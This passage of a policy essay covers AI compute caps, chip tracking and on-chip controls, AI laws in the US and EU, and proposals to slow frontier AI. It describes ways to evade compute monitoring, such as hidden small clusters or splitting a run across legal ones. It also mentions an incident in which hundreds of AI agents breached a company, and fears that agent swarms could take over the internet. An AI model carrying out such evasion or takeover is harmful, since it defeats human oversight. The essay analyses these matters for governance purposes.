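Dividing the cap by this figure gives the number of chips that could reach the cap in 90 days. The table shows this number for 10^26, and for the smaller amounts of compute that would produce an equally capable model three years later if algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold or 6-fold a year. The prices assume that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, as they did in 2025.

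| Training compute | Chips for a 90-day run | Price of the chips | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | about 32,000 | $1 billion | 12 |
| 3.7 × 10^24 | about 1,200 | $37 million | 380 |
| 4.6 × 10^23 | about 150 | $5 million | 3,000 |

The last column shows how many random checks would cut the chance of missing an illegal run to 1% at a company that has declared 100,000 chips, each of which keeps a record of its work. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in the run, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Even 3,000 checks would be manageable, so small runs are not the main difficulty at a site that inspectors already know about.

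Hidden sites are much harder to monitor. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so they would find a site with 32,000 chips. A site with 1,200 would use a little over one megawatt, as many ordinary industrial buildings do, so inspectors would need sales records, electricity bills or informants to find it. A site with 150 chips would need about 19 standard servers, which would fit in one room.

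A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. About 300 chips can do as much computation in a year as 1,200 can in 90 days, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting the size of unmonitored clusters as well as the size of training runs. They estimate that, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

### Checking what the chips did

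A legal and an illegal training run can use the same hardware, so an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what its chips have been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method with three parts:

- On the chip, built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory.
- At the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. For every saved copy, the developer must produce the transcript that accounts for it. The inspector and developer then check that retraining from the transcript would have produced those weights.
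- In the supply chain, governments keep track of every chip, so that a developer cannot declare some chips and hide the rest.

To protect trade secrets, the developer would hand over hashes, short codes computed from the data that do not reveal its contents. Shavit wanted the method to work even against government hackers. He presented it as a design with unsolved problems, including how to prove that a transcript is genuine.

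He also excluded personal computers, because policing them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The method therefore cannot detect small training runs or stop people from copying an illegally trained model.

There are many more chips to track now than in 2023, when Shavit wrote that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. That leaves about 3.4 million in the hands of smaller companies or unknown owners. One in 10,000 of those, or about 340 chips, would be more than enough for the smallest run in the table.

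### Fixed and falling caps

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap just as they weaken a fixed threshold. After three years, a run of 10^26 operations would match a model that originally needed 2.7 × 10^27 if efficiency tripled each year, or 2.2 × 10^28 if it grew 6-fold each year. The cap would still slow progress, because developers could no longer increase compute as well, but it would not keep any given ability out of reach for long.

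Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but then they would have to police smaller and smaller clusters. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the 32,000-chip cluster in the table would shrink to 16 chips in about seven years and to a single chip in nine and a half. Faster chips would shorten both periods. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

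They therefore want to restrict the research itself. They cite as precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. AI research would be harder to keep secret, since thousands of people already have the skills and much of the work is public. But without some limit on research, regulators would eventually have to either police a falling cap intrusively or admit that it no longer works.

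*The Closing Window* identifies another way a cap could fail. If developers learned to train one dangerous model across many small clusters, each cluster could be legal even though the whole run was not. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their permitted size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The last two measures would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

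### The overhang argument

A cap on training would not stop companies from buying chips, because they would still need chips to run existing models. If a government later lifted the cap, or a developer broke it, all those chips would be available for training at once. At the rate used above, a data centre with 100,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours and reach 10^26 in 29 days.

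Some people worry that limiting training compute while chips keep improving would create unused capacity, which they call an "overhang". Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes a hypothetical worldwide ban on AI progress that ends completely after five years. Chips would have improved during the ban, so developers could immediately train much larger models. Society would have no chance to adjust to the models in between, and some people conclude that a pause would be more dangerous than steady progress.

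The size of the jump is very uncertain. The largest training runs have grown at least 4-fold a year, or about 1,000-fold over five years, but most of that growth came from higher spending. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a developer with an unchanged budget could afford only about five times as much compute after the ban. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the outcome somewhere between a paused company catching up to where it would have been and resuming at its old rate.

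Heninger looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. That is only weak evidence about AI, since few technologies have stopped while their main input kept getting cheaper.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes a better criticism, that people use "overhang" for different claims. One is that a pause would do more harm than good, and another is only that it would help less than it seems to. An overhang easily supports the weaker claim. The stronger claim requires showing that the fast progress after a pause would do more harm than the extra years for safety research and legislation would do good. The argument for it is particularly weak if the government raises the cap in steps.

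Gradual steps do not help if a country breaks the agreement. The MIRI draft would let the coalition's council limit yearly chip production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the same chips run useful models that they consider safe.

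American export controls hold back Chinese developers, but without a cap on training compute, OpenAI and Google remain free to train with as many chips as they can buy. A cap in the United States alone would restrict American developers but not Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months. A country that wanted to slow the most advanced developers without letting others take the lead would need both policies, or an agreement with its rivals.

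### Locating chips after sale

Governments can also regulate chips after they leave the factory. The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence bill negotiations, would do this through location checks. Inspections or company declarations would be enough, but the method hardest to evade uses signals. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server in a known place contacts the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing.

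In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. It is now difficult to argue that the technology cannot work, because Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

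Location verification may still achieve less than its supporters hope. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the cost of a software-only system at under $1 million for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommended physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warned that significant shortcomings limit the value of location checks.

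Location checks cover only chips whose makers cooperate. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, and checks on Nvidia's products would not have caught that. Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing, so they can enforce export controls but not a cap on training compute.

### Controls built into chips

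A chip that could measure or limit its own use might enforce both limits on training compute and regulation of hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that export controls have to be very broad, and therefore costly, to work on their own. It recommended that NIST lead a government group on these on-chip mechanisms, and that the Commerce Department encourage companies to develop them through promises to buy secure chips.

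In RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues looked for technical features that could justify exempting a chip from export controls. They noted that the H100 already has counters for its operations and data traffic, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports. Engineers could add circuits that stop the chip when it reaches a maximum set by a licence. The existing counters are a poor basis for a treaty, though, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and a chip's owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

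Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each checking for a valid authorisation, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip down.

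### Privacy, security and power

Nvidia opposes built-in controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." This is a weak objection to the Chip Security Act, because the bill's text rules out reading it as a requirement for a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. The objection is much stronger against licences that chips need to run, which Foster plans to propose next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Anyone who stole the signing keys, or found a flaw in the circuits, might be able to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on.

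Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that even location checks would create vulnerabilities and burden trusted American companies while doing little to stop smuggling. He prefers stricter checks on customers and resellers. Those checks are worth having anyway, but they cannot show whether a chip has moved since the sale.

Supporters of built-in controls answer the privacy objection by arguing that the alternatives could intrude more on privacy. CNAS (2024) warned that preventing misuse without export controls could require intrusive surveillance. A chip that reported only its total operations would reveal less than an inspector reading a company's training code, as the MIRI draft requires for runs above 10^22 operations. This advantage depends on the chip reporting nothing else, which outsiders would need some way to check.

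The concentration of power is the hardest objection to answer. Under the MIRI draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China could remotely disable chips anywhere in the coalition if it could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course is worse because superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control. That reply will convince only those who think superintelligence is possible and fairly near. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to authorise a chip. This would prevent one government from approving forbidden work alone, but if every party had to agree, any of them could shut a chip down by refusing.

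### What is ready in 2026

The most intrusive methods of verification are the readiest, and the more discreet ones still need years of work:

| Method | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | In use, but each company sees only its own customers |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Work for large sites |
| Location checks by signal | Feasible in software; Nvidia's tool covers a small share of chips |
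| Inspectors, cameras and switching chips off | Possible now, but expensive and politically difficult |
| Software that recognises AI training | 95% accurate with cooperative users; untested against evasion |
| Cryptographic proof of a training run | Needs research |
| Tamper-resistant meters and limits on chips | Need research |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimated that governments could verify rules for data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that all sides trusted.

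Built-in controls would take longer. CNAS estimated that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If companies started now, the chips would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match today's 10^26 run with about 75 chips in mid-2032, or about five at the end of 2034.

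Scher and colleagues think companies could add controls to existing chips in one to two years once the technology was ready, if governments already knew where the chips were. In the best case the controls would arrive in 2029, when the equivalent run would still need about 2,000 chips. Governments therefore have a reason to begin location checks early, even though the checks cannot enforce a cap by themselves.

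## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below lists the main measures, with the European Union's AI Act for comparison. The "Months" column gives the time from the first public proposal, or from the date of issue if there was no proposal, to the day companies had to comply. The last column converts those months into doublings of the AI time horizon, at the long-run rate of one every seven months and the recent rate of one every four.

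| Measure | Proposed | Signed or issued | Duties begin | First enforced | First revised or repealed | Months | Doublings (7 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2025 | Fines possible since Aug 2026 | – | 51 | 7.3 / 12.8 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | Dec 2027 | – | Postponed Jul 2026 | 79 | 11.3 / 19.8 |
| Chip export controls | – | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 | At once, through licences | Oct 2023 | 0 | 0 |
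| Biden's executive order | – | Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | No known penalty | Repealed Jan 2025 | 3 | 0.4 / 0.8 |
| Rule on rented chips | Oct 2023 | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | – | – | 37 | 5.3 / 9.3 |
| California SB 1047 | Feb 2024 | Vetoed Sep 2024 | Never | – | – | – | – |
| Colorado AI Act | Apr 2024 | May 2024 | Jan 2027, as rewritten | – | Postponed Aug 2025, replaced May 2026 | 33 | 4.7 / 8.3 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | – | Jan 2025 | Never | – | Dropped May 2025 | – | – |
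| California SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | No known penalty | – | 12 | 1.7 / 3.0 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | – | Mar 2026 | 22 | 3.1 / 5.5 |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2027 | – | – | 8 | 1.1 / 2.0 |

The seven-month rate is the fairer one for the European rows, which begin in 2021.

Very little enforcement has happened. The Commerce Department could enforce its chip controls from the start by refusing licences, but no company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under Biden's order or any of the state AI laws.

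The measures that took effect fastest also changed soonest. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, the original chip limits a year and Biden's order fifteen months, and officials could change each one without a vote in Congress. Colorado is the only state to have replaced its law, and it needed three attempts.

### Where the time went

Legislatures caused less of the delay than their reputation suggests. By the table's dates, the four state laws that governors signed took a combined 75 months to go from proposal to the start of their duties, and 55 of those months came after the signature. Colorado accounts for 32 of the 55. The other three laws together took 19 months before the signature and 23 after it. Illinois's audits start later still, 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed the law.

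Drafting took longest in the US federal government and the EU. The Commerce Department took 317 days just to propose its rule on company reports, so the rule was still unfinished when Trump took office. The rule on rented chips took 37 months, though probably more because of disagreement inside the government than because the text was hard to write. Newsom's veto delayed California's rules on safety protocols and incident reports by about a year, and its rules on audits by longer.

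A badly chosen definition can also delay the effect of a law already in force. SB 53's reporting duty began in January 2026, but a duty that clearly covers something like the Hugging Face breach may not begin before 2028. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself wanted the law strengthened, but by then it was 24 August, a week before the legislature's deadline for passing bills.

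### Laws that technology outran and laws that politics stopped

Technology moved faster than some of these rules. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations probably missed several of the best models of 2025, because developers had learned to get better results from less compute. The 2022 chip limits failed within about a month, but mainly because Nvidia slowed an existing chip until it fell below the published limit, not because of new technology.

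Politics stopped more of these rules than technological change did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump revoked Biden's order and dropped the Diffusion Rule, and Colorado's governor and businesses opposed the state's AI Act until legislators replaced it. Most of the objections, such as cost, paperwork and federal overreach, didn't depend on what AI could do at the time. Politics also shaped SB 53's definition of an incident, which technology seems to have outrun because nobody had yet seen hundreds of agents break into a company. An earlier version of the bill covered some incidents that caused no harm, but Wiener narrowed it to satisfy opponents.

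Technology and politics are harder to separate than this suggests, because fast progress also affects what legislators believe. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that in AI's first commercial years, anyone who looked only at what it could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app, so few policymakers wanted more than a hands-off approach. The House members who called SB 1047's concerns hypothetical were describing the models of 2024 accurately. As progress speeds up, less time passes between the first convincing warning and serious harm. If a legislature needs a year to respond, AI's time horizon doubles about twice in that year at the old rate and three times at the new one.

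### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. Like Colorado's later Act, the draft regulated AI mainly by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

The EU benefited from its slowness. The European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add duties for developers of general-purpose models before reaching a deal in December 2023. If they had passed the Commission's text within a year, the new law would have barely covered the most important AI products.

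The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 through a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (National Law Review, July 2026).

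Colorado and the EU both postponed their rules based on use, whereas the EU and California started their rules for frontier developers on time. Rules on uses such as hiring or lending affect thousands of businesses in different industries, so they face more opposition and need more detailed standards.

Standards for such uses are hard to write, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a law and policy scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislators and regulators have a "technical deficit" and struggle to turn goals such as fairness into requirements that engineers can test. Governments have therefore turned to private standards bodies, but these have mostly written procedures rather than testable requirements. The main ISO standard for managing AI, for example, requires a business to set its own objectives and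 check its progress towards them.

Hadfield and Clark also see a "democratic deficit". Whether a hiring system is fair is partly a political question, and standards committees consist mostly of engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards. Few people minded when engineers alone set standards for steam boilers, because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions.

China has moved faster. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a national standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody knows how the tests affect the quality or cost of the models. Chinese officials can also intervene in companies in ways that democratic governments cannot. But the tests show that government bodies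 can write precise technical rules within about a year.

The EU's AI Act could also help American regulators. Arnold and Llerena point out that it lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. American officials might then learn from the Commission about an incident that no American law required a company to report.

### Designs meant to adapt

Hadfield and Clark describe three families of methods for regulating things that change. Performance-based rules set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. Management-based rules require each company to assess its own risks and write a plan, as SB 53 does. Under "meta-regulation", regulators and companies keep revising the rules as they learn from experience. In 2010 the policy scholars Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that both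 collect new evidence and revise their rules in response. SB 53 provides for collecting evidence, but only the legislature can revise its rules.

Among the American measures, only the chip controls have tested what happens when an agency can change a rule's definitions. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to close the gap that Nvidia had used, and officials later used the same power to loosen the controls. An agency with this power can therefore keep a rule current or weaken it, depending on who runs the agency. Arnold and Llerena recommend a narrow version of this power for incident reports, which would limit the damage a hostile administration could do.

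**Scheduled reviews.** California's first yearly review of its definitions is due on 1 January 2027, so it has no results yet. Air pollution law has a longer record. Since 1977, Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and environmental groups and states have had to sue to make it act. A review date is still useful because outsiders can enforce it in court, but California's review ends in a recommendation that the legislature can ignore.

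Congress's June 2026 draft on AI would have blocked some state laws, with the block expiring after three years, but it never became law. An expiry date favours whoever gains if legislators do nothing. Putting one on a ban on state laws would protect states, but putting one on a safety duty would help companies, which would only need to block its renewal. Congress can also let useful laws lapse by accident. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks expired for about six weeks during the government shutdown in autumn 2025, although both parties supported it.

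**Duties tied to a company's own framework** have applied in California since January 2026. They adapt easily, because a company can rewrite its framework whenever its models change. But the company also decides how much to promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. By doing this, a company could keep its ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce.

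The first public test of SB 53 may concern a promise that OpenAI did put in writing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released its newest models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. If that is right, the attorney general would have a simple case, because he would only have to compare what OpenAI promised with what it published. But such a case may lead companies to promise less.

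**Outside auditors.** No American law requires an audit of a frontier developer before 2028. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to do so, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept the promise, because that much access is expensive and could expose trade secrets. This suggests that the legal right to see unredacted documents, which Illinois gives its auditors, will be important.

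**General law.** Laws against nuisance, fraud and negligence need no updating for AI. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face breach, about as long as the time horizon has recently taken to double. According to the Associated Press, at least eight other states had already sued the company over harm from its chatbot, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. None of these cases has yet produced a final judgment. General law works only if new statutes leave it in place. Amodei argues that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from liability, and Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval.

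### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose a more ambitious design that combines several of these. They first set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), when GPT-2 was OpenAI's newest language model. It would work as follows:

1. The government sets a result that it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that result.
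3. AI companies must hire one of the licensed regulators, but they can choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.
5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since all of them would have to meet the government's standard. Profits should attract money and engineers that government agencies cannot. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. Countries would not need to agree on common rules, because each could license whichever regulators met its own goals. A company could then satisfy several countries by hiring one regulator.

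One example for frontier models is testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Licensed testers would have to show with "high confidence" that nobody could use known attacks to get such help. A group of government experts would decide what counts as high confidence and could raise the standard as testing methods improved, without a new statute.

No government has tried the full scheme for AI. The FRONTIER Act's proposal for licensed verifiers comes closest, but Congress has not passed the Act. California and Illinois have each adopted only part of the scheme.

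The main difficulty is that a government can judge private regulators by their results only when failures are common enough to count. It can count car accidents every month, but it can't wait for several biological attacks to find out which regulator's tests were too easy. For such risks the government would have to judge the tests themselves, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply. Companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, as they do with auditors. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem, since they were officially recognized in the United States but paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

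Hadfield and Clark accept that governments need enough technical skill to make the threat of losing a licence credible. The federal AI testing centre, in its weakened state, lacks that skill. Regulatory markets may therefore suit Colorado's problem better than California's, because an official can measure and compare how often a hiring program rejects men and women.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that officials do not yet know enough to write good rules. Amodei links it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners lack the detailed knowledge spread among many people. Amodei largely accepted the argument for AI until recently. He thought laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks, so Anthropic at first supported only disclosure rules.

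The American record gives this argument some support. Legislators copied a compute threshold that nobody had justified, and three states adopted a definition of an incident that probably excluded the first major one. Colorado's legislature argued over a law for two years and then replaced it. Bad rules also last, because companies build their compliance around them and legislators move on. Meanwhile, courts can apply old laws to facts that nobody predicted, as California is now asking a court to do.

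However, old laws mostly apply after harm or deception. That is acceptable when a company can pay for the damage, but not when thousands of people could die. These laws also depend on evidence that companies hold. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, which suggests that even the developer may not have the facts in time. Waiting therefore makes more sense for detailed technical requirements than for disclosure. Reporting an incident is a small burden, and without such reports legislators may know no more in two years than they do now.

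### The case that law can keep up

Supporters of regulation can point out that governments have acted quickly when they wanted to. Illinois took about eight weeks to enact its audit law, and Trump took about as long to respond to Mythos. Federal officials have also used export controls against finished models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

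Duties such as incident reporting apply to weak and strong models alike, so only a few parts of a law, such as thresholds and tests, need frequent revision. Legislators can leave those parts to an agency. Most of the delay in the four state laws came after the governor's signature, so legislatures could also save a lot of time by shortening the period companies get to prepare, at least for large companies that already follow similar rules elsewhere.

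Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Outside testers would examine each model above a compute threshold for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Amodei has a commercial interest in the proposal because his company could afford the tests more easily than a small competitor, but the government could also block his company's models.

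The fastest actions were also the least like law. When officials suspend one company's model under a power meant for exports, other developers learn little about what they must do. A statute such as the FRONTIER Act would give them a procedure and a right to appeal, but Congress has not passed one. Governments can move fast in an emergency, and single states can pass laws quickly, but the federal government has not yet shown that it can act quickly by statute.

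### Slowing AI down

A third view is that AI companies should slow down to give governments and safety researchers time to catch up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement did not ask for a pause. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI research later if they had to.

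They addressed governments because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off cooperating.

Amodei went further in September. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this has changed. The growing use of AI to build better AI and the Hugging Face breach persuaded him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. California's SB 53 took 12 months from its proposal for its duties to take effect, so a law proposed after his warning might well come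 too late.

He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November he proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian countries would not stop.

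Slower AI progress would help legislators. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the time horizon would grow about 2.8-fold during the 12 months that SB 53 took, compared with 8-fold now. Cutting the legislative process to six months would have the same effect, but slower AI progress would also help courts, auditors and safety researchers, who cannot easily work twice as fast.

A slowdown needs rules too. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. An agreement with China would need ways to check compliance, and the most discreet of these are still years from ready. Amodei's answer, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take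 time". Companies can adopt such standards quickly, but they can also drop them quickly under commercial pressure.

Extra time would help only if governments used it. California had seven weeks between the Hugging Face breach and the end of its 2026 session but apparently did not change the definition that had failed. In the nine months between Newsom's veto and his experts' report, however, the state prepared a law he was willing to sign. Legislators seem to use time better when they have a deadline and a specific task, so a slowdown would probably help most if Congress set both.

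Some voters have chosen a cruder way to slow the industry. In November 2026 they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures may make it harder for companies to get computing power, but they don't make the models safer or give officials information about what the models can do.
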